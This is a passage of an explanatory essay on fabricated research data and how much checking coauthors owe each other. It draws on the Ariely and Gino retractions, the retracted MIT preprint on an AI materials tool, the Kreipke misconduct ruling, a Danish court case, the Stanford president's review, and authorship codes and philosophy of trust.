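Two of the coauthors had noticed something odd before publication. Mazar found that the effect in the file was the opposite of what they expected, with higher mileage among people who had signed at the bottom. Ariely replied that he had accidentally switched the two groups' labels while preparing the file, and she switched them back. People do make such mistakes, but the labels determined whether the study supported or contradicted the hypothesis, and Mazar had only Ariely's word for which version was right. The insurer could have told her which customers had received which form.

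Bazerman thought the data looked implausible when he first read the combined paper in 2011. A coauthor assured him that they were accurate, but he kept asking until another coauthor gave him a better explanation at a conference and briefly showed him the data file on a laptop. By his own account, he did not examine the file more closely or ask anyone else to. He was more persistent than most of the people in these four cases, but he stopped asking when he heard a plausible explanation.

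In 2020 the five authors and two other researchers reported that they could not reproduce the effect, and they posted the insurance data online. They had noticed that the two groups' odometers already differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed anything, which should not happen if the insurer had assigned customers to the forms at random. They suspected a failure of randomisation. A group of researchers who chose to remain anonymous looked further and took what they found to Data Colada, a blog on which three behavioural scientists scrutinise published research. Data Colada published the evidence in August 2021:

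- Mileage between the two odometer readings was spread evenly from 0 to 50,000 miles and then stopped abruptly. In real data, most cars would cluster around a typical distance and a few would have gone much further.
- Many of the earlier readings were round numbers, as one would expect from people reporting their own mileage. The later readings showed no such rounding, although customers had supposedly written them on a form by hand.
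- Half of the earlier readings were in the font Calibri and half in Cambria. Almost every Calibri entry had a near twin in Cambria, with a reading less than 1,000 miles away. Somebody had apparently copied the original rows and added a random number to each.

All five authors agreed that the data were fabricated, and the journal retracted the paper, but who fabricated them is harder to establish. The properties of the spreadsheet that Ariely emailed to Mazar showed that he had created the file and was the last to edit it, but he could have pasted in figures that someone else had sent him. Ariely denied manipulating the data and said that someone at the insurance company, The Hartford, must have done it. In 2023 the company told the radio programme *Planet Money* that it had given Ariely data on far fewer cars than the published file contained, and that somebody had since altered the figures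 and added invented ones. Ariely has said that his employer, Duke University, investigated and found no evidence that he falsified data or knowingly used false data.

### A separate allegation, and the coauthors who went back

In June 2023 Data Colada published evidence of tampering in one of the same paper's laboratory experiments. This allegation concerned Gino, a Harvard professor, and was unrelated to the insurance data. An Excel file keeps a hidden record of the order in which it calculates formulas, and Data Colada used this record to argue that someone had moved several participants' rows from one experimental group to another. It also published evidence about three of her other papers. Harvard had already investigated and concluded that she had committed misconduct. It placed her on unpaid leave that month and revoked her tenure in 2025.

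Gino denies ever falsifying data. She sued Harvard and the three bloggers for $25 million, claiming among other things that they had defamed her. In September 2024 a judge dismissed all her claims against the bloggers and her defamation claim against Harvard, but allowed some breach of contract claims to go ahead. The judge did not rule on who had changed the spreadsheets.

Gino had published with more than 140 researchers, many of them early in their careers, and readers now had reason to wonder about all of their joint papers. In November 2023 a group of her coauthors set up the Many Co-Authors project to review more than 130 of these papers. They asked each paper's authors who had collected the data for each study and whether the original data were still available.

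Years after publication, the project's organisers tried to reconstruct where the data had come from. They had to ask because papers in the field seldom identify who collected which data, just as the Bell Labs papers did not identify who had done which experiment. The answers could help coauthors whose studies Gino had never handled, but they could not show that the data in those studies were sound, or that the data she did handle were fabricated. Showing either would require comparing each dataset with its originals, and only some of the originals still existed.

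### Endorsers of the MIT preprint

Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had no coauthors to deceive. In November 2024 he posted a preprint, a paper not yet peer reviewed, about an AI tool for inventing new materials. He reported that a large American company, which he did not name, had given the tool to 1,018 scientists in its research laboratory at random times. He also reported that scientists with access to it discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents.

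Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two of MIT's best-known economists, lent the preprint credibility by praising it in the press. Acemoglu had just won the Nobel prize. Neither was a coauthor, so no rule on authorship required them to have seen the data. Newspaper readers could hardly have known this, and may well have assumed that two experts at the student's own university had looked into it. The results were also convenient for economists, who had little evidence from real laboratories to settle their debate about whether AI speeds up research.

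In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science contacted Acemoglu and Autor to ask how the tool worked and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have gained so much from it. The two economists could not resolve his doubts and took them to MIT, which carried out a confidential review. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", and asked the preprint server and the economics journal considering the paper to withdraw it. By then Toner-Rodgers had left the university. MIT cited student privacy and did not publish the review's findings, so its announcement does not establish whether he made up the whole dataset, part of it or only the account of where it came from.

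Like Green, Acemoglu and Autor acted when someone brought doubts to them. But Stuart Buck, a writer on research policy, described in a newsletter the backlash he had faced for questioning the preprint. Kalla read the newsletter and told Retraction Watch that critics had accused Buck of "not following proper etiquette". Kalla recognised the concerns that he and Broockman had had ten years earlier.

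### What people accepted instead of the originals

Green, Coppock and Mazar each had a processed file with one row per person or car. Fabrication is much easier to detect in such a file than in a table of averages, because someone inventing individual rows has to imitate all the irregularities of real people. LaCour's file and the insurance file both lacked some of those irregularities, and outsiders proved it using data that the coauthors had held for years. The coauthors had been checking whether the analysis was correct, but to catch the fabrication they would have needed to ask whether people really behave this way, for instance whether drivers cover 45,000 miles as often as 15,000. Nobody outside Surgisphere is known to have run that kind of test on its patient records, and critics had to work from the published totals.

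Reputation was the most common substitute for seeing the original data, and it could be circular. Jon Krosnick, a Stanford psychologist who studies attitude change, found LaCour's findings implausible when a radio producer described them to him. He stopped doubting them when he saw Green's name on the paper, because he trusted Green completely. But Green's confidence rested on files from LaCour. Mehra's reputation probably reassured readers about Surgisphere in the same way, as Acemoglu's and Autor's probably did about the preprint. Readers can infer something about researchers' competence and honesty from their reputations, but not whether they have seen the data.

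Confidentiality is a harder substitute to dismiss because there are often good reasons for it. Survey researchers have to protect their participants, hospitals their patients, and companies their trade secrets. But a duty to hide what is in the records seldom prevents someone from showing that the records exist. Vavreck would have accepted almost any evidence that LaCour's survey had taken place, such as an invoice from the survey firm, which would not have revealed any participant's views on gay marriage. Confidentiality does not explain why a collaborator cannot show even that much.

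Finally, people accepted results because they seemed believable, or because somebody could explain what was odd about them. These are reasons to take the hypothesis seriously, but they provide very little evidence about the data. The effect of signing at the top disappeared when the authors tested it again. LaCour's main idea gained support in 2016, when Broockman and Kalla published a real experiment in which ten-minute conversations at the door reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Although this was close to what LaCour had reported, his survey data were still worthless.

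## When has someone been found culpable for data another person fabricated?

No inquiry is known to have found Green, Mehra or Mazar guilty of misconduct, though they had papers retracted because they had trusted data that someone else supplied. But in May 2018 a judge found that Christian Kreipke, who studied brain injuries at Wayne State University in Detroit, had committed research misconduct by using false images, although nobody had proved that he made them or knew they were false. A Danish committee had reached a similar conclusion about a senior professor in 2013, but a court overturned it. In 2023 a panel of scientists cleared the president of Stanford University of misconduct, but criticised his oversight of his laboratories and his failure to correct the record.

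### The legal test

Keith Sickendick, who heard Kreipke's case, is an administrative law judge, an official who decides disputes between a federal agency and the people it regulates. According to his 126-page decision, which HHS published, the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) had to prove four things:

- There was fabricated, falsified or plagiarised material.
- Kreipke used it in proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research supported by the Public Health Service (PHS).
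- His conduct departed significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community.
- He acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

ORI had to prove each of these by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely true than not), and if it failed on one, there was no misconduct. Kreipke had to prove any defence of honest error, but the judge also had to weigh evidence of honest error when deciding whether ORI had proved Kreipke's state of mind.

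The federal rule then in force did not define the three mental states, an omission Sickendick called inexplicable, so he took his definitions from dictionaries. Under those definitions, a researcher acts intentionally if they mean to use false material, and knowingly if they use it while aware that it is false. ORI did not have to show that the researcher wanted to mislead anyone.

Recklessness was harder to define. ORI wanted it to cover people who should have known of an increased risk that their material was false. Kreipke wanted to limit it to people who knew the risk was substantial or unjustifiably high and went ahead anyway. Sickendick first defined it as acting "without proper caution despite a known risk for harm". But his test for the case was whether Kreipke had used material without proper care and had disregarded, or been indifferent to, the risk that it was false. This test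 omitted the word "known", which matters because people can be called indifferent to a risk they never thought about.

### What ORI could and could not prove

Kreipke studied blood flow in the brains of injured rats. He joined the laboratory of Jose Rafols as a research assistant in 2004 and took it over in late 2009. In February 2011 a former graduate student accused him of misconduct, and a year later the university dismissed him. In 2016 ORI charged him with 64 uses of falsely labelled images and graphs in seven grant applications, three articles, five posters and a book.

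One of these images shows stained nerve cells as bright spots on a black background. In Kreipke's grant applications, the label indicated that the rat had received an antibody. The same pattern of spots appeared in a 2011 article and on several posters, labeled as treatment with the drug clazosentan.

ORI's evidence about who had done this was weak. Its investigator traced images to "Respondent's computer", but could not show which of the laboratory's computers that was, and everyone there could use all of them. ORI also never established the investigator's qualifications, so the judge gave the image analysis little weight. Rafols refused to be interviewed, and the university did not collect his hard drive until 17 months after the others. ORI described some of Kreipke's emails as a smoking gun. They showed him editing and sending out drafts with false images, but not that he knew the images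 were false.

ORI had no expert who could testify which labels were wrong. Sickendick reasoned that if one picture has two incompatible labels, at least one is probably false. Kreipke then helped fill the gap in ORI's case by agreeing, when Sickendick questioned him, that the clazosentan labels were incorrect.

Sickendick found falsification, not fabrication, and did not determine who had mislabelled the images, so the decision is not quite an example of someone being blamed for another person's proven fabrication. A colleague or Kreipke himself might have done it, or some of the labels might have resulted from a mix-up of badly named files. The case matters for deceived collaborators because the judge found misconduct without proof that Kreipke had made the false images or recognised them as false.

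### Why trusting colleagues was no defence

Kreipke testified that he took it "on good faith" that his collaborators had already validated their data. He did not think scientists commonly asked each other for proof. Paula Dore-Duffy, who had used images from the laboratory in her own grant applications, gave a similar account to investigators from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), where Kreipke also worked. She said she had known Rafols for 25 or 30 years and would have accepted anything from his laboratory unless she saw something wrong. ORI offered no evidence that researchers in Detroit behaved differently.

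Sickendick accepted that this might well be normal practice there, but he did not accept that it excused Kreipke. He defined the relevant research community as everyone who applies for or receives PHS money, and held that the federal rule sets that community's practices. Under the rule, researchers have an "affirmative duty" to protect PHS funds by ensuring the integrity of the work. He concluded that no local custom could override this duty and that any breach of the rule was a significant departure from the community's practices.

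Under this reasoning, the third of the four requirements, a departure from accepted practice, is met almost automatically. Once false material has gone into a grant application, the custom that let it through counts as unacceptable, however many careful scientists follow it. The committee on Schön's work at Bell Labs had also borrowed the federal policy, but it compared his coauthors' conduct with practice at other laboratories in their fields and found no departure. By Sickendick's method, the coauthors would have departed from accepted practice as soon as they published Schön's graphs, and only their state of mind could have cleared them of misconduct.

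The judge gave two reasons for calling Kreipke reckless. The first applies to any researcher who includes data "without validation of the accuracy of the information". Other researchers rely on published results, and false ones waste public money, so the judge reasoned that such a researcher fails to take proper care and is indifferent to the risk. If this is right, the professor in the mouse study was reckless simply for not checking the spreadsheet.

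The second reason concerned what Kreipke knew about his own laboratory:

- The university had dismissed a previous head in 2008 and taken away that person's computers and notebooks, although many of the images dated from that time.
- The laboratory was disorganised and kept poor records when he joined. By his own account, oversight began only in 2010, when he hired an administrator.
- Virtually everyone who worked there could get into all the computers and notebooks.
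- One of the people with access was hostile to him.

Sickendick concluded from all this that Kreipke could not just assume the images were reliable. This reason would not apply to the mouse professor, who had no such warnings.

Sickendick did not say whether either reason would have been enough on its own, but the second is much more convincing. If using data without validating them is always reckless, recklessness hardly differs from ordinary carelessness, which he had already accepted is not misconduct. By that standard, Dore-Duffy would also have been reckless, and nobody charged her.

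His treatment of honest error has a similar weakness. He rejected the defence partly because Kreipke had never considered whether the images were false, but people who make honest mistakes usually haven't considered whether they are wrong.

### First authors, principal investigators and everyone else

Sickendick found nothing in the law that presumes an author, editor or principal investigator (the scientist who leads a grant-funded project) to be liable for false content. But he thought that being the principal investigator on an application, or the first author of an article or poster, supports an inference that the person is responsible for its content. A presumption would normally have required Kreipke to produce evidence against it, whereas a judge may draw an inference from the facts but does not have to.

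In practice, the order of names decided many of the charges. Kreipke was not liable for a grant application led by Rafols, an article with Dore-Duffy as first author, or someone else's chapter in a book he had co-edited. He was liable for a 2010 article because his name came first, although he testified that it was really Rafols's article and implied that he had not written it. He was also liable for a wrongly described image in one of his own applications. He testified that Dore-Duffy had written the description. If so, this is the charge on which he was most clearly held responsible for another person's false statement.

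This approach lets people know in advance who will have to answer for a document, spares a coauthor who contributed one measurement, and puts responsibility on the person who would receive the grant. But in biomedical research the first author is often a junior scientist who did most of the laboratory work, while the head of the laboratory is listed last. Such a first author may be well placed to check the data but not to demand records from a supervisor. The American Physical Society's guidelines, which base responsibility on what each coauthor did, avoid this problem but are harder to apply.

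Sickendick acknowledged that the rule was broad enough for ORI to pursue almost anyone named on the documents. He found the university's explanations for not investigating Rafols neither reasonable nor credible. Even so, he treated the choice of whom to charge as a matter for the university and ORI, so the failure to investigate Rafols did not prevent a finding against Kreipke.

### From 64 charges to 23, and from ten years to five

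The judge found that Kreipke "recklessly caused or permitted" 23 instances of misconduct. Many of the other charges failed because Kreipke was neither the principal investigator nor the first author, because ORI could not show that anyone had presented three of the posters, or because there was no expert to establish that a label was wrong.

ORI had asked for ten years' debarment, which excludes a person from federal grants and contracts. Sickendick recommended five, along with a five-year ban on advising the PHS, citing the much smaller number of proven instances and that recklessness is less serious than intent. He also thought that other people, whom nobody had investigated, were probably implicated. ORI had counted it against Kreipke that he contested the charges and showed no remorse. Sickendick was reluctant to penalise anyone for using a legal right. He wrote that "expecting remorse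 prior to enlightenment is not a reasonable expectation", as he believed Kreipke sincerely thought he had relied reasonably on others.

A different judge had reviewed some of the same conduct in 2017, after Kreipke accused the VA of retaliating against him for whistleblowing. She found that he had been lax in overseeing the laboratory, so the inaccuracies could have been inadvertent. That finding helped him because the VA had to show by clear and convincing evidence that he meant to deceive. The same lax oversight counted against him in ORI's case because ORI had to prove only recklessness.

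### Does everyone now have to check everything?

Richard Goldstein, a lawyer who represents scientists accused of misconduct, thought the decision could change how laboratories everywhere work. He wrote in *Are you liable for misconduct by scientific collaborators?* that senior scientists must now insist on some validation of their colleagues' data, even without a hint that anything is wrong. He expected judges, universities and ORI to refer to the decision for many years.

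Goldstein's account differs from the decision. He wrote that Kreipke "did not falsify or fabricate any data" and did not know that any were false, but Judge Sickendick found only that ORI had failed to prove otherwise. Goldstein also blamed another scientist for the falsification, although the judge never identified who was responsible. And he described principal investigators and first authors as "presumably responsible" for their work, although the judge had expressly refused to create a presumption.

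The judge's general remarks about validation partly support Goldstein's main warning, but the warning leaves out how much the finding also depended on what Kreipke knew about his laboratory. A scientist in a well-run laboratory, with good records and no warning signs, could fairly argue that Kreipke's case was different. The decision is also a recommendation by one administrative law judge, so other judges may learn from it but do not have to follow it.

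A reader of Goldstein's article objected to the idea of such liability, arguing that if a bank teller embezzles money, the branch manager may deserve a penalty for lax oversight but has not embezzled anything. Sickendick could answer that Kreipke's offence was recklessly using false images, not making them. That is a fair reading of the rule, but the objection still has force because "research misconduct" covers both offences, and most people who hear that a scientist committed it will assume the worse one.

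### Would the new definition of recklessness have saved him?

The federal government has since defined the term in HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), which took effect on 1 January 2025. Universities must apply the new policy to allegations they receive from 1 January 2026. For earlier allegations, they must use the 2005 version unless the university and the accused researcher both choose the new one in writing, according to a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2024).

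Under section 93.231, a person acts recklessly if they propose, perform or review research, or report its results, "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". The Office of Research Integrity's *State of Mind Guidance* (2026) repeats this wording and says that determining someone's state of mind is often among the hardest parts of a case.

This is narrower than the test Sickendick applied. The risk must be known, which rules out ORI's old argument that a researcher should have known. It also undermines the judge's general reason, because a professor who has no grounds for doubt does not ignore a known risk by failing to check a spreadsheet. If knowing that some researchers fabricate data were enough, every scientist would meet the requirement.

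The judge's second reason would still partly apply, since Kreipke knew about the state of his laboratory. However, the new definition requires a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, not just a risk that something is wrong. Poor records and shared computers make it likely that someone will mislabel a picture by accident. Kreipke could argue that he knew his laboratory was disorganized but had no reason to think anyone was dishonest. A hostile colleague with access to the files sounds more like a risk of tampering. But the suspicious incident Kreipke described, when he found this colleague at his office computer, happened in February 2011, after he had submitted the grant applications.

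Several of the 23 instances were in applications from 2008 and early 2009, before he took charge of the laboratory, which could also help him. A judge applying the new definition would need to identify what he knew when he submitted each document and why that knowledge pointed to falsification. Someone who saw the facts as Sickendick did could still find him reckless, most plausibly because of the missing notebooks and computers, but probably for fewer than 23 instances.

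The revised rule also defines accepted practices. As Bass, Berry & Sims show, these now include "commonly accepted professional codes or norms" among PHS-funded researchers as a whole, as well as the practices set by the rule and by funding agencies. This confirms Sickendick's view that the relevant community is national. But it also allows a new defense, that scientists throughout the country rely on trusted colleagues in good faith. Kreipke had evidence only about Detroit, whereas a researcher today could cite the medical editors' guidance that authors should have confidence in the integrity of their coauthors' contributions. Sickendick would presumably reply that the rule still includes the duty to protect public funds.

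The procedural changes might matter more to someone in Kreipke's position than either definition. Under the old rule, he had a hearing with witnesses, at which the judge considered the evidence afresh and rejected almost two-thirds of the charges. The new rule drops the sections on discovery, witnesses and the hearing, and bases the appeal on the record of the earlier proceedings. A researcher might therefore have a better argument about recklessness but less chance to expose a weak investigation.

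### The Danish professor whom a court cleared

A Danish case raised the question of whether a coauthor should have noticed manipulation in images that a known specialist had made. Milena Penkowa, a neuroscientist at the University of Copenhagen, examined tissue samples with other research groups. In 2012 an international panel appointed by the university reported suspecting deliberate misconduct in 15 of her papers. Bente Klarlund Pedersen, a professor of medicine who studies the effects of exercise, had published several papers with her.

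The Danish Committees on Scientific Dishonesty, a national body, investigated Klarlund Pedersen as well. The rules at the time covered fabrication, falsification, plagiarism and other serious breaches of good scientific practice, if the researcher acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Gross negligence is a severe lack of care. Unlike recklessness under the new American definition, it does not necessarily require knowing of the risk.

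In December 2013 the committees found her guilty of scientific dishonesty. They thought she had been grossly negligent in failing to react to signs of manipulation in work with Penkowa, but they did not accuse her of manipulating any images herself. They also criticised her for not telling readers when different papers used muscle samples from the same experiments, an issue unrelated to Penkowa's images.

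Klarlund Pedersen sued the committees, and in February 2015 the High Court of Eastern Denmark ruled that they had not had sufficient grounds for finding that she had acted dishonestly. Neither side seriously disputed that Penkowa, not Klarlund Pedersen, was the source of the suspect images. They disagreed about how serious a coauthor's own failings must be to count as dishonesty, and the court required more serious failings than the committees had.

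The American test was on its face harder to meet, since Sickendick's definition at least began with a known risk. Yet Kreipke lost and Klarlund Pedersen won. One relevant difference is that Klarlund Pedersen relied on an identifiable person with expertise she lacked, while Kreipke relied on files whose origin nobody could establish, in a laboratory he came to run. It is more reasonable to trust a specialist's account of her own work than a label that could have come from anyone.

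In 2017, Denmark changed its law to limit misconduct to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed intentionally or with gross negligence. Universities handle lesser breaches themselves as "questionable research practice", so they can criticise a coauthor's carelessness without calling it dishonesty.

### Stanford's president

Marc Tessier-Lavigne, a neuroscientist, was president of Stanford when its student newspaper reported in November 2022 on allegations of altered images in papers he had coauthored. The university's trustees commissioned a review by outside lawyers and a panel of five scientists, who examined twelve papers and reported in July 2023. Tessier-Lavigne was a principal author of five of the papers, and the panel found that other people appeared to have manipulated data in at least four of those five.

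The Stanford panel concluded that the laboratory head had not manipulated any data himself, had not known that others were doing so, and had not been reckless in failing to detect the manipulation before publication. It considered whether he had reason to suspect anything at the time. Sickendick's general remarks about validation could have led to a different answer, because a laboratory head who publishes manipulated images has evidently not validated them well enough.

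The panel did criticise him for how often different people had manipulated data or fallen short of good practice in his laboratories, at more than one institution. It thought this was unusually frequent and suggested that he could have overseen and managed the laboratories better. A single dishonest researcher can deceive a careful supervisor, but when the problem recurs with different people, the supervision becomes a plausible part of the explanation.

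The panel also found that, on several occasions between 2001 and 2021, he had not corrected the scientific record decisively when concerns arose. In 2015 he did approach two journals about three of the papers. *Cell* told him that no correction was necessary, while *Science* accepted corrections to two papers but by mistake never published them. The panel thought he should have pursued the matter. When the report came out, he announced his resignation as president, though he remained a professor. He also said he would retract three papers and correct two.

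This second criticism is easier to defend than the first because it does not depend on guessing what better supervision would have revealed. Before publication, Tessier-Lavigne would have had to find the manipulation himself. Afterwards, other people pointed to specific images in his papers, and he only had to follow up. Leaving an old paper uncorrected is probably not misconduct under the American rule, which applies to proposing, performing, reviewing and reporting research. But a scientist who receives a credible warning that a figure was manipulated, and then reuses it in a new grant application without investigating, is taking the kind of known risk that the new definition describes.

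## How much checking does each collaborator owe?

The judge in Kreipke's case, the Danish court and the Stanford panel each decided whether a scientist's failures were serious enough to count as misconduct. None of them specified how much checking would have been enough. Professional bodies and ethicists have proposed four standards:

- Joint responsibility: every author answers for the whole paper unless it states otherwise.
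- Divided responsibility: each author answers for their own part and must help resolve questions about the rest.
- A guarantor: one named person answers for everything.
- Role-based duties: each person owes the checks that go with their job in the project.

### What the codes require

ALLEA, a federation of European academies of sciences and humanities, endorses joint responsibility in *The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* (2023). Under the code, authors agree to be responsible for the content of a publication "unless specified otherwise in the publication", and all partners in a collaboration take responsibility for the integrity of the research. The 2017 edition, which Helgesson and Eriksson quote, made all authors "fully responsible". ALLEA has since dropped "fully" and now also asks authors to include, where possible, a statement describing each author's responsibilities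 and contributions.

A statement from a 2010 conference in Singapore has a similar rule. Authors should normally take joint responsibility, and anyone who answers only for certain aspects should say so in the publication. COPE helped develop the statement and encourages editors to adopt it, but cautions that it mainly reflects the views of the attendees (COPE, 2011).

One argument for joint responsibility is that all the authors share the credit. Daniele Fanelli, who studies scientific misconduct, told The Scientist that it would be odd if a fraudulent paper's authors had no responsibility, since they would have received undue credit had nobody found the problem. This is a good reason to hold them all accountable, for example by expecting them to retract the paper and give up the credit, but a weaker reason to blame them all.

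The exception in these codes may matter more than the rule, because authors may be able to opt out of joint responsibility with a sentence or two. Helgesson and Eriksson complained that the codes did not clarify whether an ordinary contribution statement, such as "X collected the data", limits the other authors' responsibility. ALLEA's new wording suggests that it can, if the statement covers who is responsible for what as well as who did what.

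The main codes supporting divided responsibility come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) and the Council of Science Editors. ICMJE's fourth criterion for authorship begins with an agreement "to be accountable for all aspects of the work", which some readers think makes every author answer for everything. Helgesson and Eriksson reply that this reading is reasonable only if one ignores the later part about resolving questions. They take the criterion to mean that authors must cooperate with investigators, for instance by handing over protocols and emails.

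Under the Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities*, authors are accountable for the parts of the work they did and should be able to identify who did the rest. The council recommends the authorship criteria in *Transparency in authors' contributions and responsibilities to promote integrity in scientific publication* (McNutt, Bradford and colleagues, 2018), under which authors also agree to ensure that questions about parts they weren't involved in are investigated and resolved, and that the outcome is documented in the literature.

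Most of these duties begin only when somebody raises a question. Before publication, authors mainly need confidence in each other. ICMJE asks for "full confidence" when a large group writes a paper, although confidence is hardest to justify in large groups. The Government of Canada's *RCR Framework Interpretations*, which explain the country's rules on responsible conduct of research, also require authors to be familiar with their coauthors' work. But a person can be familiar with fabricated work and still be confident in it, as Green was with LaCour's survey.

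The newest proposal, from Kiermer, Adams and colleagues (2026) in *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science*, combines divided responsibility with a guarantor. They argue that it is often unrealistic to hold every author accountable for all aspects of a paper. They propose that each author answer for their own contribution and that at least one team member be responsible for the quality and integrity of the whole. They also want "at least some authors" to make sure that questions get resolved, whereas McNutt and colleagues, whose group included Kiermer, had asked this of every author.

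Researchers may not find much guidance at their own universities. Kiermer and colleagues report that 145 of the 146 leading American research universities had authorship guidelines on their websites in 2024, but only 61 explicitly linked credit with accountability, and 59 told prospective authors to meet and discuss what they expected of each other.

Supporters of guarantors disagree about what the job involves. The American Psychological Association, as quoted by Helgesson and Eriksson, expects the primary author to make sure that the data are accurate, which requires some checking. Kiermer and colleagues say the job includes being able to identify which coauthor is responsible for which part, which a person can do without looking at the data.

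In 2007 an editorial in *Nature* proposed that at least one author sign a statement vouching for the paper and accept the consequences of any major problems. Dozens of readers responded on the journal's website, almost all negatively. Ferric Fang, a microbiologist who studies misconduct, asked in *The Scientist* whether the signer was supposed to fly to each laboratory to inspect it, and how the signer could be sure even then. His objection is strong if guarantors must know that everything in the paper is true, but weaker if they only have to know where the original records are and to have looked at some of them.

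Helgesson and Eriksson do not think any one author can take full moral responsibility for a large collaboration, since researchers often collaborate because nobody has all the necessary expertise. They propose assigning duties by role, and specifying which events call for action and what the action should be. One person can have several roles, so a principal investigator who supervises a doctoral student would have further duties towards that student. Duties can also shift during a project. If a doctoral student comes across evidence of misconduct, the student has the most urgent duty to act, even if a senior colleague is responsible for monitoring the laboratory.

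### Why nobody can check everything

The best-known argument that researchers have to rely on each other comes from the philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). In his example, A has evidence for a claim, while B has none but has good reasons to think that A does. Hardwig argues that B can rationally believe the claim, but that B's reasons add no evidence for it. A chain of people relying on each other is therefore sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. In the mouse study, the professor may have had excellent reasons to trust the postdoc, and the postdoc to trust the technician, but those reasons were not evidence for the eight invented numbers.

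Hardwig then argues that someone who relies on an expert often cannot get the evidence themselves. They may lack the time, the training or even the ability, and asking a second expert about the first only means relying on another person. People who insisted on working everything out for themselves would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than people who deferred to experts.

Scientists are in B's position too. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, who measured how often a beam of light produced certain short-lived particles. One of them told him that about 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups in different places then searched more than two million pictures to find 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Anyone repeating the work alone would have finished long after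 the result was obsolete. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things for which only others have the evidence, or the group knows them and no individual does.

Hardwig took the argument further in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991). Rolin's *Trust in Science* cites that paper for the point that gathering and analysing evidence often takes more time or money than one person has. Hardwig argued that if B cannot check A's evidence, B's belief depends on A's character. A has to be truthful, competent, careful and realistic about the limits of their own knowledge.

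Researchers still depend on their collaborators even when they can watch them work. Whitbeck (1995), in *Truth and Trustworthiness in Research*, notes that a researcher from another discipline might recognise gross incompetence but would not understand the implications of everything they saw. She adds that laboratory heads often admit they have too much data to check even their own graduate students' results, and would try only if they had reason to doubt them.

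Hanne Andersen, a philosopher of science at Aarhus University, told The Scientist that without trust, researchers would have to check everything their colleagues did. In that case, she asked, "why collaborate in the first place?" In *Co-author responsibility* (2014), she distinguished trusting that a colleague is honest (moral trust) from trusting that the colleague is competent (epistemic trust).

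This distinction is useful because different evidence supports each kind of trust. Years of good work with a difficult technique are a reason to think someone is competent with it, but a much weaker reason to think they would never invent a result. Checks also differ in what they test. Coppock's review of LaCour's code, for example, tested competence but not honesty.

Hardwig's argument shows that nobody can check everything, but people can still check some things. He notes that he can choose where to be intellectually independent, and that scientists do repeat an experiment when it is important and "something seems fishy about it". His argument therefore limits how much checking a collaborator can owe, but it doesn't settle what they should check within that limit.

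Some philosophers doubt that collaborators need to trust each other. Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, distinguishes trusting colleagues from relying on them. Trusting a colleague's report means assuming that the colleague has good reasons for it, while relying on the colleague means assuming only that they are able to give a report based on good reasons and are trying to do so. For example, a lost hiker can follow directions from a stranger who is unsure of the way without quite believing them, and ask again after meeting someone else.

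Machery applies this to a senior scientist who discovered that a postdoc had been making up data. She had stopped reviewing his original data after seeing his exciting first results. Machery advises that she can go on collaborating without trust, as long as she has genuine indications of her colleagues' competence and intentions. But a fabricator is not trying to give an honest report, so someone who merely relies on a fabricator is also making a false assumption. The advantage of Machery's approach is that it encourages people to ask again, which helps only if the second source does not depend on the first. In a laboratory, the instrument's output files could be that second source, like the second stranger in the hiker example.

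*Accountability and Values in Radically Collaborative Research* (2014), by Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Rebecca Kukla, describes a more serious problem. In some very large studies, people with different skills make judgement calls at many sites, and their interests and values influence those calls. No single person can justify all of them, even if named as guarantor. The paper argues that accountability in such studies requires a model of how the collaboration works, including its members' conflicting interests and how these affect the methods. This is a good argument against demanding a guarantor for a paper with hundreds of authors, but it does little to excuse the canvassing study, which had two authors, or the *Lancet* paper based on Surgisphere's data, which had four.

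### Is there a duty to look without a reason?

Helgesson and Eriksson conclude that collaborators have no general duty to scrutinise each other's work if nothing indicates a need for it. They start from the principle that blame for research misconduct should follow the same rules as blame for other wrongdoing, and so requires intention or recklessness, neither of which applies to an author who had no sign of trouble. They add that routine scrutiny would make most collaborations too burdensome to be attractive.

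They do expect every author to be attentive. Besides unusually fast output, their warning signs include results that look too good to be true, the disappearance of an outcome the study set out to measure, and a passing remark about a procedure that doesn't seem quite right. Any of these may be innocent. Someone who puts the wrong image on a slide may have made a mistake. But a coauthor who ignores a series of such hints is harder to excuse.

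One objection to this rule is that many signs appear only to people who look. In the insurance study, the mileage figures stopped abruptly at 50,000, but a coauthor could see this only by opening the file and plotting them. The rule could also reward people for not looking. Mazar, who asked about the reversed effect and accepted the answer, is more exposed to criticism than a coauthor who never opened the file.

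Defenders of the rule can reply that looking often fails. Ben Bonavida, a cancer researcher at UCLA, told The Scientist that he had met regularly with a visiting graduate student, gone over her data and seen the images from all her protein tests. They published a paper in 2007, which anonymous commenters questioned on the website PubPeer in April 2014. Within a week, the former student had confessed to manipulating images. UCLA cleared Bonavida. If authors had to keep looking until they found every sign of fraud, they could never be sure they had done enough. This is a reason to limit the duty to look, but it doesn't show that authors have no such duty.

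A better reply to the objection draws on Helgesson and Eriksson's own proposal about roles. A group can assign one person to open the original records whether or not anything seems wrong. Someone who agrees to do this and doesn't is at fault even without a warning sign, and the other authors don't have to repeat the work.

A group that assigns no checks would still seem to owe none. Helgesson and Eriksson partly address this problem by wanting universities to set the duties in advance. They also mention, while discussing deterrence, that one could criticise authors merely for publishing without a robust data management plan that makes clear who is responsible for what. ALLEA similarly expects partners to agree formally at the outset on research integrity standards and on how to handle possible misconduct.

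Together, these positions suggest that every collaborator should at least ask who will look at the original records. Asking takes a minute, requires no expertise and accuses nobody. Failing to ask is a small fault compared with fabricating results or ignoring a clear warning.

### One invented paper under the four standards

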